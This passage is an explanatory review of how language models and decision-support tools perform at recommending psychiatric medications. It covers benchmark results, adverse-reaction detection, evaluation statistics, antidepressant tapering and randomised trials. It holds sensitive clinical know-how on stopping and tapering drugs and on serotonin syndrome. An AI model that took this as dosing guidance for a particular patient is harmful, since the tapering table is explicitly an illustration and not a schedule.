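| Accuracy | No significant difference | 0.0645 |
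| Conciseness | GPT-4o was more concise | 0.0019 |
| Readability | No significant difference | 0.0892 |
| Clarity | Psychiatrists were clearer | 0.0059 |

The accuracy result does not establish that GPT-4o is as accurate as a psychiatrist. If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large would appear about 6% of the time (p = 0.0645). That is just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance, and a larger study might have found a significant difference. The clarity result is also limited because no patient judged whether the answers were clear.

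Patients may get less information than clinicians do. Flathers and colleagues audited 41 models, which recommended the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone for obsessive-compulsive disorder in more than 80% of answers to clinicians but fewer than 20% of answers to patients and families. The caution with patients and families was reasonable, since the models rated both drugs slightly below zero as first choices.

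Omitting medication is harder to defend in binge-eating disorder. Twenty models never recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only approved drug, when patients asked an open question, yet they gave it an average rating of +2.2 out of 3 as a first choice for those same patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the models recommended lisdexamfetamine in 79% of answers, but patients who don't know that a drug exists may never ask about medication.

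In a test described by Leung and colleagues, 7% to 14% of models' answers to questions from an online counselling forum contained unauthorised medical advice. These percentages don't measure how much of the advice was wrong.

### Posts about bad reactions

Patients often ask about a drug because they feel worse. In *Lived Experience Not Found*, Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues (2024) collected Reddit posts from 2019 that mentioned both a psychiatric drug and an unpleasant symptom. Two doctors and a medical student decided whether each post described an adverse reaction to the drug. All three initially agreed on only 48% of the posts and settled the rest by discussion. Of the 239 posts in the final set, 133 described a reaction.

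Nine models from 2024 or earlier then labelled the same posts. Claude 3 Opus was the most accurate, at 77.4%, but it wrongly found a reaction in 42% of the posts that didn't describe one. Claude 3 Haiku made this mistake in 97% of them. Its accuracy was 56.5%, barely better than the 55.6% it would have got by saying that every post described a reaction.

The models did even worse at identifying the type of reaction. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo did best, getting 57.6% right. Always answering that the reaction was unrelated to dose would have scored 70%, because 93 of the 133 reactions were of that type. With five similar examples in the prompt, the best model reached 74.4%.

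The type of reaction matters because different types can need opposite treatments. Lowering the dose may help if a side effect comes from too high a dose, but lowering it further will probably make symptoms worse if they come from withdrawal, as they did in 22 of the posts.

For each post that described a reaction, the most experienced doctor also wrote a reply. The researchers used GPT-4o to break the models' replies into separate suggestions and check how many agreed with the doctor's. On average, 70.9% of the suggestions from OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, agreed with the doctor's reply, compared with 65.3% for GPT-4 Turbo and 54.7% for the largest Llama model. Most of the suggestions that didn't match were general advice on topics such as diet and sleep.

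This score measures only what a model added, so a reply that just told the person to call their doctor could score 100% despite omitting a warning not to stop the drug suddenly. The score also counts an unnecessary tip about diet and a dangerous instruction as equal mistakes.

The paper's finding that the models' advice was less practical than the doctor's needs similar caution. About 83% of the doctor's suggestions counted as practical, compared with 63% for GPT-4 Turbo. But a model's suggestion could count only if it agreed with the doctor's, a condition the doctor's own suggestions met automatically. Much of the gap therefore reflects disagreement with one doctor. The models' replies were also harder to read than the doctor's, though, and that comparison did not depend on whether their advice agreed.

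### Stopping a drug suddenly

When no clinician reads a chatbot's answer, the most worrying error is advice that leads someone to stop an antidepressant abruptly. A patient can do that immediately without consulting anyone, whereas starting a new antidepressant normally requires a prescriber, who may notice that the chatbot was wrong.

About half of people who try to stop antidepressants have unpleasant withdrawal symptoms, which can last for weeks or months, according to *Acceptability and optimisation of resources to support antidepressant cessation*. Patients and doctors often mistake these symptoms for a relapse, so patients may stay on the drug for years without needing it.

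Lam and colleagues recommend tapering antidepressants over several weeks or months, with longer gaps between reductions towards the end. Fluoxetine doesn't need tapering because it leaves the body so slowly. People who have taken an antidepressant for less than four weeks can taper over two weeks or less. If symptoms become severe, the patient can return to the previous dose and reduce it more slowly.

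Even a gradual reduction in an SSRI can go wrong if the dose is cut in equal steps. SSRIs work by occupying the molecules that clear serotonin away, and small doses already occupy many of them, so each equal cut reduces occupancy by more than the last. As an illustration, suppose the share occupied is dose ÷ (dose + 5), with the dose in milligrams. The 5 is an assumed figure, and this example is not a schedule for any real drug.

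| Dose | Share occupied | Fall from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 80% | |
| 15 mg | 75% | 5 points |
| 10 mg | 67% | 8 points |
| 5 mg | 50% | 17 points |
| 0 mg | 0% | 50 points |

The last cut has ten times the effect of the first. For equal falls of 20 points, the doses would have to be 20, 7.5, 3.3, 1.25 and 0 mg. This approach, called hyperbolic tapering, often requires smaller doses than ordinary tablets provide. A chatbot that suggests cutting the dose by a quarter of the original amount each month would sound careful, but the last cut would be the hardest.

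False alarms are also more dangerous when a patient reads them. If GPT-5 lists a nonexistent interaction in intensive care, a pharmacist can dismiss it, but a patient who reads the same warning at home may stop taking the antidepressant or the warfarin. Patients may also stop a drug if a model attributes an unrelated symptom to it, as all nine models in the Reddit test tended to do.

A fixed rule against stopping an antidepressant suddenly would also be unsafe. Lam and colleagues make an exception for serious side effects such as serotonin syndrome. Someone who has just added the painkiller tramadol to sertraline and is now sweating, shaking and confused needs emergency care, and advice to taper over several weeks could be fatal. Chatbots can miss emergencies, as the late-life depression benchmark showed. They may also fail to ask about over-the-counter remedies such as St John's wort, which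 can cause serotonin syndrome when combined with an SSRI.

To distinguish withdrawal from a dangerous reaction, a chatbot has to find out what the person takes, when they last took it and what changed before the symptoms began. The doctor in the Reddit study used a set structure for every reply, which included asking for more information before suggesting what to do.

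## How to test a model's drug recommendations

A hospital that wants a language model to suggest antidepressants will find very little evidence from real care. Of the 66 studies that Leung and colleagues reviewed, 37 used vignettes or simulations, 22 tested models on existing data, and seven were prospective, meaning that people used the model live or researchers collected new data. Thirteen of the 14 studies of clinical decision support used vignettes, and the other was a simulated training exercise. The hospital will therefore have to run its own test. A sound test has eight steps, which a reviewer can also use to check a published study.

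### 1. Define the decision

The question "Which drug next?" is too vague to test. A hospital has to specify the illness, the patients, who will read the answer and which answers the model may give.

In tests of next-step treatment, the model can usually recommend only drugs. But sometimes the best advice is to change nothing until someone has checked whether the patient is taking the tablets, and the model will then be wrong whichever drug it names. The permitted answers should include keeping the current drug and referring the patient to a specialist. Testers should also decide in advance how many answers the model may give, because including the experts' first choice in a list of five is far easier than ranking it first.

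### 2. Draw cases from real records

Generating vignettes from treatment frequencies in hospital records, as the bipolar study did, is better than inventing patients from memory. But if a program draws each detail separately, it can produce combinations that clinics hardly ever see and miss common ones, such as obesity with diabetes.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOHARM, a benchmark built from 100 real cases. The cases were drawn from 4,356 written requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Doctors altered details such as exact ages and laboratory values so that nobody could identify the patients. The benchmark covers ten specialties. Psychiatry isn't one of them, but the method would work there.

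Real requests are often incomplete. In 61% of the NOHARM cases, the reviewing specialists added missing details or made small changes to the recommended care. These additions make the scoring fairer but the cases easier than the originals. A hospital could test a model on both versions to see how much it depends on a complete description.

Wu's team also picked cases for their clinical significance, so its error rates apply to difficult consultations. To learn how often a model would make mistakes in the hospital's own clinic, a hospital needs to test it on a random sample of recent patients. It should also test dangerous cases, such as patients with seizures or poor kidney function, and report those results separately.

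The cases must also be new to the model. If they were in its training data, it may repeat a memorised answer and do much worse with a real patient. Wu and colleagues published some of their cases and kept the rest private. They then had two models memorise the public cases. Both scored almost perfectly on those and much lower on the private ones. None of the models being tested showed such a gap, so they had probably not memorised the public cases.

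A hospital's own records are unlikely to be in any model's training data, but sending them to a commercial service could add them to it. When Wu's team tested commercial clinical tools, they asked for connections that stored no data.

Another check is to make small changes to a case that should not affect the advice. Specialists approved ten such changes for each NOHARM case, for example adding an item of medical history. Every model scored lower on the altered cases, so a test that uses only one version of each case will tend to overestimate a model's performance.

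### 3. Have several experts answer separately

At least three specialists should judge each case, without conferring and before anyone sees the model's answers. With a single expert, the test measures how closely the model matches one person's habits. If the experts discuss the cases first, the most senior may decide the answer, and the hospital can't measure how much they disagree.

The format of the experts' answers also matters. Each expert in the bipolar study listed only five bad drugs, so a dangerous drug that every expert ranked sixth worst would have counted as harmless. For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had eight language models propose good and bad options for each case, and doctors merged the duplicates. Three physicians then rated each of the remaining 4,249 options from 1 to 9, so the panel had already judged most of what a model might suggest.

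### 4. Fix the model version and the prompt

Perlis and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on vignettes of bipolar depression. They recorded the exact model version, switched off web search and started a new session for each vignette. If the version isn't fixed, the developer may replace the model during the test, and the average result won't describe either model accurately.

The team should also write the prompt using practice cases that aren't in the test. Suppose it instead tries ten equally good prompts on the test cases, and chance moves each score up or down by about 5 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 8 points too high on average. The inflation is usually smaller when the team tests all the prompts on the same cases, but it doesn't disappear.

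Perlis and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make the answers as repeatable as possible. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variation, because this can change the score. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies by question, spread evenly from one-third to 100%. Its average score is 67%. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, which raises the score to 75% even though the model's underlying probabilities are the same.

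If a model would name a dangerous drug in one answer out of ten at the clinic's usual temperature setting, a test at temperature 0 may never reveal it. The test should therefore use the same setting the clinic will use.

### 5. Repeat the runs, but count the patients

A single run per patient can mislead because the model's answers vary. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing such tests, results from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Repeated runs also help expose occasional errors. A poor choice that appears in 10% of runs for a particular patient has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five runs and an 88% chance in 20.

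But 20 answers about one patient are not 20 patients. Miller's formula for the variance of an average score separates the two sources of variation:

variance = (*B* + *W*/*K*) ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of patients and *K* the number of runs for each. *B* measures how much the model's true success rate differs between patients, and *W* how much its answers vary for the same patient. More runs reduce only the second part. With the values in Miller's example (*B* = 1/12 and *W* = 1/6), the same 1,000 runs give very different precision depending on how the researchers divide them:

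| Patients | Runs for each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 4.3 percentage points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 |

The bipolar study used the first layout, understandably, because adding a run is easy, whereas adding a patient takes up several experts' time. But the runs should not be analysed as if each were a separate patient. On a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which treats the answers as independent. With 20 runs per vignette, the correct standard error could be up to 4.5 times the naive one (the square root of 20).

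Counting runs as patients is most misleading when a model makes no errors at all. In the treatment-resistant study by Perlis and colleagues, Qwen made no poor choice in 320 runs. If the true rate of poor choices is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

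| Independent cases with no poor choice | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 320 | 0.9% |

Qwen's 320 runs came from only 20 vignettes, so the real upper limit on its error rate is somewhere between 0.9% and 14%. Because the runs all came out the same, they contain no information about how errors cluster by patient and can't narrow that range. A cautious hospital should therefore use 14%.

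The shortcut 3/*n* gives nearly the same limits as the exact formula for large samples. Drug-safety specialists use it when a trial records no cases of a side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts the shortcut to samples above 30, so the exact formula is better for 20 vignettes. The exact formula can also be adapted to other confidence levels. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* claims the same advantage for a similar formula.

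The upper limit on the error rate can be high for subgroups. If only five of the 20 patients had kidney disease and the model made no errors with them, its error rate for patients like them could still be as high as 45%. To bring that limit down to 5%, the hospital would need to test the model on 59 such patients without an error.

### 6. Score benefit and harm separately

In Perlis's 2023 test, one answer could contain both an excellent drug and a dangerous one. In a single overall score, the excellent drug can offset the dangerous one, so a hospital needs separate scores for good choices and for harm.

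A study that tests whether a model chooses good drugs should report both raw agreement with experts and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Chance agreement is calculated by multiplying, for each drug, the share of patients for whom the experts chose it by the share for whom the model did, then adding up the results. If the experts choose quetiapine for half the patients, a model that recommends it for everyone agrees with them 50% of the time, but chance agreement is also 50%, so its kappa is 0.

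Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). It is (0.508 − 0.29) ÷ (1 − 0.29) = 0.31 for GPT-4 Turbo with guidelines and (0.356 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.02) = 0.34 for Qwen. If chance agreement had been 0.29 in both studies, Qwen's kappa would have been 0.09.

Kappa usually counts all disagreements equally, so a model's score falls as much for choosing the experts' second favourite as for choosing a drug that could kill the patient.

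A separate harm score deals with that. In NOHARM, an option rated 7 or more is one that the doctor should recommend, and leaving it out is an error of omission. An option rated 3 or less is one to avoid, and recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings of 1 and 9 mark the most severe errors. Here is how this might work for the teacher with bipolar depression and poor kidney function, with invented ratings:

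| Option | Panel's rating | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurasidone, an antipsychotic | 8 | Recommends it | Correct |
| Lumateperone, an equally good alternative | 8 | Omits it | No error, because one of the two is enough |
| Lithium | 2 | Recommends it | Moderate harm of commission |
| Ask about suicidal thoughts | 9 | Omits it | Severe harm of omission |

The published tests of antidepressant choice scored only the drugs the model named, so they could not have caught errors of omission. In NOHARM, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

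Wu and colleagues also scored a plan of doing nothing, which could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. The rates for the models and clinical tools in their main comparison ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. In depression care, doing nothing would mean leaving the patient on a drug that has failed. Without a score for doing nothing, a hospital can't tell whether a model with a 10% rate of severe errors is safer than leaving treatment unchanged.

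The rule for combining experts' opinions can greatly change a harm rate. In the bipolar study, a drug counted as a poor choice if any one of three experts marked it as one. In NOHARM, an error counted as severe only if all three raters called it severe. If each expert independently had a 10% chance of objecting to a drug, the first rule would mark it 27% of the time and the second 0.1%. Neither rule is wrong, but harm rates from the two studies are not comparable.

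Someone also has to match the model's free-text answers to the panel's ratings. Wu and colleagues used language models for this, and the models agreed with doctors about as well (a kappa of 0.80) as the doctors agreed with each other (0.78). By contrast, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research by Nasser in which different language models scored the same set of answers and barely agreed (0.04 on a scale similar to kappa). Deciding whether an answer mentions lithium is much easier than deciding how good the answer is. A hospital can let a model do the matching, after checking a sample by hand, but its experts should judge the quality of the answers.

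### 7. Give clinicians the identical task

A model's score means little unless clinicians have taken the same test, with the same cases, instructions, number of permitted answers and scoring. Otherwise, a hospital may repeat the unfair 2023 comparison between GPT-4 and clinicians.

In the bipolar study, each clinician received 20 of the 50 vignettes, chosen at random, which keeps the workload reasonable without favouring easy cases. However, the group was a poor match for many likely users, because only one of the 27 clinicians was a primary care physician, and primary care doctors treat much of the depression such a tool might be used for. The clinicians should come from the group that will use the system and have the reference books and databases they normally use.

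For NOHARM, 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each, and the team scored these plans against the same ratings it used for the models' plans. This comparison may still favour the models, because the scoring often counted an action as missing if the writer implied it without stating it. A busy doctor who writes "start lithium" may assume that the reader knows to order the blood tests. Having physicians and models complete the same form, with a space for monitoring and follow-up, would reduce this problem.

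### 8. Repeat the test after every update

Earlier test results may not apply after an update, which can mean a new model, a revised guideline in the prompt or a change in the supporting software.

A hospital should run the old and new versions of a model on the same patients and compare them case by case. If each version's score has a standard error of 5 points and their scores on individual patients have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 5 points. It would be about 7 points if the versions were tested on different patients. Running the old version twice also shows how much change to expect from chance alone.

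An update to a model can put new patients at risk even if the number of poor recommendations stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each make a poor choice for six patients out of 100. Clinicians' experience of when to distrust the model still holds if these are the same six patients. But if the update puts six different patients at risk, staff don't know which kinds of case to watch for.

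The private cases will also become a less reliable test as they are reused. Each time the hospital adjusts its prompt after seeing the results, the prompt fits those patients a little better, so every round needs some new cases.

### What accuracy means when experts disagree

All of these scores measure "accuracy" as agreement with a particular panel, so a model would lose marks for choosing a better drug than the panel did. The specialists in both studies also disagreed a great deal. Qwen failed to match the experts' first choice in 64.4% of its runs, but this is not an error rate in the ordinary sense, because the second group of experts failed to match it 93.6% of the time.

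GPT-4 Turbo agreed more with the bipolar panel (kappa 0.31) than the experts agreed with one another (0.10 to 0.22), but this doesn't show that the model is a better judge. It was compared with the panel's average ranking, in which differences between experts partly cancel out, while each expert was compared with another individual expert. A fair comparison would leave out one expert at a time and check whether the model or that expert agreed more with the other two.

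There is still a good case for testing a model against a consensus of specialists, since neither trials nor guidelines settle the choice of drug for a complicated patient. *Next-Step Treatment Options for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2026) surveyed ten psychiatrists at the Mayo Clinic about simulated cases to help fill this gap. A patient with a good referral would get a specialist's judgement, so it is a reasonable standard for software meant to help where specialists are scarce. Averaging the specialists' answers also removes some personal habits, though not those the whole panel shares, such as a preference learned at the same few academic hospitals.

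Experts may also agree more than these figures suggest, because asking for a single favourite makes them choose between drugs that may be almost equally good. When Wu and colleagues had specialists rate each option separately, all three ratings fell within a three-point band for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate options. Three ratings picked at random from the nine-point scale would fall that close together about 19% of the time. Psychiatrists might agree less about a fourth antidepressant, because many of these options were probably easier to judge. The bipolar paper doesn't report separately how well its experts agreed on poor choices, which would be the most useful figure for safety.

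A hospital can make its results more informative by counting any drug that most of the expert panel finds acceptable as a good choice. It should also report how much the experts agreed alongside the model's score, and separate the cases on which they agreed from those on which they didn't. A mismatch with a unanimous panel needs investigating, but it is very weak evidence about the model when the experts are split.

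### Reporting standards

Readers can check these steps only if the researchers describe them. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 19 main items, which covers the model's version and last training date, the prompts and how the researchers developed them, and settings such as temperature. Researchers should also give the dates of the oldest and newest test material to help readers judge whether it could have been in the training data. If people scored the answers, the paper should state their qualifications and how well they agreed.

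Many studies report their methods incompletely. Leung and colleagues found that mental health studies often described their prompts incompletely. None of the eight studies reviewed in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reported its prompts in full, and only one referred to TRIPOD-LLM. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found similar gaps in research on kidney disease.

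A complete report can still describe a bad test. Gallifant and colleagues state that their reporting checklist does not measure quality. A study could satisfy it with ten vignettes and one expert.

A different checklist, DECIDE-AI, applies once a system begins to influence the care of a small number of patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed its 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones with 151 experts from 18 countries (*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, 2022). They treat the clinicians who use the system as participants in the study, because a system's effect depends partly on who is using it. They also accept that developers may change the system during this stage if they do so safely and report it. In a large trial, a change partway through could make the results impossible to interpret.

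After testing a model on vignettes and before using it live, a hospital can run it in what Vasey and colleagues call shadow mode. The model receives real patients' details as they arrive, but its advice has no direct effect on their care. The hospital can then compare the model's suggestions with what clinicians prescribed and have specialists review the differences. This exposes problems that don't appear in vignettes, such as missing drug histories and badly written notes. Because nobody follows the model's advice, this test can't show whether patients would have done better on it.

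## Predicting who will respond, and trials with patients

A drug can fail a patient even if every specialist on a panel would choose it, so evidence that a model's advice helps has to come from patient outcomes. Researchers can compare a model's forecasts of how patients will do with the patients' records, or they can randomly assign patients to care with or without the model's advice. They have tested language models' forecasts, but two recent randomised trials of software that recommends antidepressants used other kinds of model.

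### Forecasting remission in 390 patients

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder*, used the records of 390 outpatients at a South Korean university hospital. Each patient had started on a single antidepressant, one of 12 in the study. After 12 weeks, 142 patients (36%) were in remission, defined as a score of 7 or less on the Hamilton scale.

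The researchers turned each patient's data into a written summary of their age, illnesses, symptoms, blood tests and drug. They then asked ChatGPT o1, ChatGPT o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether the patient would be in remission at week 12. Each model had to explain its answer in five sentences and, if the answer was no, write five more on what to try next.

Claude did best with this plain prompt when it had the largest reasoning budget, so the team tried three more elaborate prompts on it. The simplest added "Let's think step by step". Another split the question into smaller ones and then recombined them. The last included a report from OpenAI's deep research tool, which had searched the literature on how each item in the records relates to remission.

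| Prompt | Balanced accuracy | Remissions predicted (of 142) | Non-remissions predicted (of 248) | Cost for all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.6% | 102 | 152 | $11.58 |
| Step by step | 63.2% | 93 | 151 | $12.13 |
| Smaller questions | 65.2% | 69 | 203 | $57.56 |
| Research report | 67.0% | 102 | 154 | $39.56 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a program that gives everyone the same answer scores 50%. Park and colleagues say the research report improved the predictions, but with it Claude was right about only two more patients than with the plain prompt, at more than three times the cost. Splitting the question produced the most correct answers, 272 out of 390, but missed more than half of the patients who recovered.

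With this many patients, the 95% confidence interval around the best score is about 62% to 72%. The score is probably a little too high, because the team picked the best of 12 combinations of model, setting and prompt tested on the same patients. Conventional statistical models trained on the same data had balanced accuracies of 61% to 74%, so the language models had no clear advantage.

### Checking the negative predictive value

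Park and colleagues suggest using the model to identify patients who are unlikely to recover on their current drug. They cite its negative predictive value (the share of its "no" predictions that were correct), which was 0.79 overall and at least 0.75 for every drug with ten or more patients. But most patients in the study did not reach remission, so a program that always predicted "no" would also score well on this measure.

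| | Patients | Negative predictive value if the answer is always "no" | Claude's negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escitalopram | 159 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Mirtazapine | 99 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Paroxetine | 60 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Sertraline | 25 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Duloxetine | 20 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| All patients | 390 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Claude's real gain is about 16 percentage points. Its overall accuracy looks even less impressive, since it was correct for 256 patients and the program that always answered "no" would have been correct for 248. But unlike that program, Claude could tell patients apart to some extent. Of the patients it expected to recover, 52% did, compared with 21% of the rest.

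That 21% is 40 of 194 patients. A doctor who changed the treatment of everyone with a "no" would have taken those 40 off a drug they were going to recover on. ChatGPT o1, at its medium reasoning setting, made fewer mistakes of this kind. It answered "no" for 107 patients, 14 of whom recovered, for a negative predictive value of 0.87. But it identified only 93 of the 248 patients who did not recover, compared with Claude's 154, so its balanced accuracy was lower.

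Claude's negative predictive value of 0.79 would also change from clinic to clinic. It would be 0.69 if half of a clinic's patients reached remission and Claude's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

The summaries also stated whether the patient's score had fallen by at least 20% after two weeks of treatment, which a doctor choosing a drug would not know. Early improvement is a strong clue to the outcome. In one study in He and colleagues' review of statistical models for choosing antidepressants, a model's AUC rose from 0.70 before treatment to 0.79 with results from week 4 and 0.84 with results from week 6.

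The summaries included the average dose over the full 12 weeks, which nobody could know at week 2. Doctors often raise the dose when a patient isn't improving, so the average may have partly revealed the outcome. Repeating the test once without the dose and once with only the two-week result would show how much the rest of the summary contributes.

A psychiatrist and two trainees rated Claude's explanations and treatment suggestions from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.3 for medical correctness, 4.2 for helpfulness and 3.6 for how human the text seemed. They rated only the 256 cases in which the prediction was right, but a doctor using the system would also read explanations for the 134 wrong predictions, without knowing which were wrong. The raters also disagreed about whether the explanations fitted the predictions, with averages from 3.4 to 4.9. The reported standard deviation of one trainee's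 ratings is 2.6, which is impossible on a five-point scale, so the paper's table contains at least one error.

### Forecasting an outcome and choosing a drug

Even an excellent forecast may not help a doctor choose between drugs. A prognostic feature changes a patient's chance of recovery whichever drug they take, while a predictive feature changes which drug is better for them. These invented figures show the difference:

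| Patient | Chance of remission on drug A | Chance of remission on drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill for a few months | 45% | 45% |
| Ill for many years | 25% | 25% |
| Sleeps badly | 40% | 25% |
| Sleeps well | 25% | 40% |

Knowing how long a patient has been ill improves the forecast but doesn't help in choosing between the two drugs, whereas knowing how the patient sleeps does. Park's study can't show which features help with that choice, because each patient took only one drug and nobody knows how they would have done on another. For the same reason, it can't show whether the treatments Claude suggested for patients with a "no" would have worked.

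He and colleagues found the same problem in research on statistical models. Of 5,370 records, only 19 studies met their criteria, which required results for at least two drug treatments. Most of the 19 did not formally separate prognostic from predictive features. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, but the high scores came mainly from small studies that used brain scans or similar measurements and tested the model only on their own patients. Seven studies tested a model on outside data, usually with more modest results. In one of these studies, the models averaged 70.1% balanced accuracy on the researchers' own data, but the only model tested on outside data reached 61.3%.

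Some evidence suggests that drug-specific prediction is possible. One group trained separate models for the SSRI escitalopram and the tricyclic nortriptyline. Each had an AUC of 0.77 for its own drug but only 0.57 to 0.62 for the other. If the models had relied only on prognostic features, they should have worked about equally well for both drugs. In another study, a model trained on patients taking sertraline did predict response to escitalopram better than chance, which is less surprising because both are SSRIs.

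Only one of the 19 studies built a single model to rank treatments for the same patient. The model covered ten treatments and had an AUC of 0.65. In a simulation, choosing treatments with the model led to a remission rate of 54%, compared with 43% when treatments were assigned at random. Doctors don't prescribe at random, so the gain over ordinary care might be smaller. The developers then presented the model to clinicians.

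### AID-ME: software that predicts remission

Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (2025), tested a system from the Montreal company Aifred Health. They randomly assigned 47 clinicians, rather than patients, to use the software or not. In this cluster design, each clinician's patients form a group that receives the same kind of care, so clinicians can't apply what they learn from the software to patients in the comparison group.

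The comparison group received more support than most clinicians get:

| | Clinicians with the software | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the Canadian depression guideline | Yes | Yes |
| Patients' questionnaire results | In the software | As PDF files |
| Guideline options matched to the patient's severity and progress | Yes | No |
| Predicted chance of remission on each of ten treatments | Yes | No |

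The predictions came from a neural network trained on data from 9,042 patients in 21 studies. It covered eight single drugs and two combinations, and the software listed them in order of predicted chance of remission. Clinicians could prescribe whatever they liked. Neither the patients nor the people who rated their symptoms knew which group each patient was in.

Of the 42 patients analysed in the software group, 12 (28.6%) had a MADRS score below 11 when they left the study, compared with none of the 19 in the other group (p = 0.01). Average scores fell by 12.0 points in the software group and 4.9 in the other. A difference of seven points would matter to patients, but its statistical significance was borderline.

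The remission result is fragile because the comparison group had only 19 patients. Benrimoh and colleagues note that about 10% of similar patients reach remission in other studies, so they would have expected about two remissions in this group. With one, the p value would have been 0.05, and with two it would have been 0.19. The test also treats patients as independent, although those who share a clinician may have similar outcomes. This probably makes only a small difference, since there were about two patients per clinician.

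The clinicians in the two groups may also have differed. Those with the software brought in 53 patients and those without it 21, so the clinicians with the software may have been more enthusiastic about the study and tried harder with treatment. Eleven of the 53 patients never had a second MADRS score, and counting them as not in remission lowers that group's remission rate from 28.6% to 22.6%. The trial stopped early when its funding ran out, and many of the researchers worked for Aifred or owned shares in it.

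It is also unclear whether the neural network helped. About two-thirds of the clinicians opened its predictions at the first treatment visit, but almost none did later, as the designers intended. Clinicians kept using the guideline steps, which 80% opened at the second visit and 47% at the last. The network also tended to rank escitalopram first, so its advice was less personalized than a ranked list suggests. Regular reminders to follow the guideline could explain the benefit just as well as the predictions could. Testing this would require a trial with a third group whose clinicians had the guideline steps but no predictions.

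### PETRUSHKA: adding the patient's preferences

The PETRUSHKA tool, from the University of Oxford, combines predictions about each drug with the patient's views on side effects. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, explain how it works. To predict symptoms after eight weeks, the tool first estimates how the patient would do on fluoxetine, using the records of 187,757 patients in English general practice who took it. It then adds the expected difference between fluoxetine and each other drug, which comes from 130 trials with about 40,000 participants:

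predicted result on drug X = predicted result on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine

The tool uses similar methods to estimate the chance of stopping each drug and of each side effect. The clinician can rule out unsuitable drugs beforehand, and the patient chooses which side effects they most want to avoid. Efficacy, side effects and the chance of staying on the drug each make up a third of the final score. The patient's choices determine how the side-effect third is divided.

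Here is a simplified example with two drugs and invented scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

| | Mirtazapine | Sertraline |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Staying on the drug | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Avoiding weight gain | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Avoiding sexual problems | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Total if the patient cares only about weight** | **0.50** | **0.70** |
| **Total if the patient cares only about sex** | **0.77** | **0.53** |

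The patient and clinician see the three highest-scoring drugs, each with up to five dots for the strength of the recommendation and the predicted risk of the chosen side effects. They see a drug's name only after selecting that drug, so a familiar brand can't influence their choice.

The trial, reported in *JAMA* (2026), randomly assigned 520 eligible adults at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or to usual care. By week 8, 41 of 241 patients in the tool group (17%) had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in usual care. For roughly every ten patients who used the tool, one more was still taking the drug than in usual care. Fewer patients in the tool group stopped because of side effects (9% compared with 16%).

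### Whether PETRUSHKA patients felt better

Staying on a drug is useful only if the drug helps, and reports of the trial differ on this. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) describes greater improvement in depression and anxiety at 24 weeks. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports the same improvement but adds that assessors who didn't know the patients' groups found no significant difference. The two accounts are compatible because they refer to different measures:

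| Measure | Who gave the score | Week 8 | Week 24, tool against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | Patient, who knew the group | No significant difference | 7.1 against 9.2 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | Patient, who knew the group | No significant difference | 4.6 against 5.8 |
| Depression and anxiety | Assessor, who did not know the group | No significant difference | No significant difference |

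The *JAMA* report gives an adjusted difference of 1.92 points on the PHQ-9, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 3.06. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, but bias could. Patients who had helped to choose a drug with a new tool may have rated themselves more favourably. Only 129 patients in each group, about half of those in the trial, had a PHQ-9 score at 24 weeks, and the missing half may have fared differently. The blinded ratings might have missed a small effect on symptoms, but for now the firm finding is that more patients kept taking their tablets.

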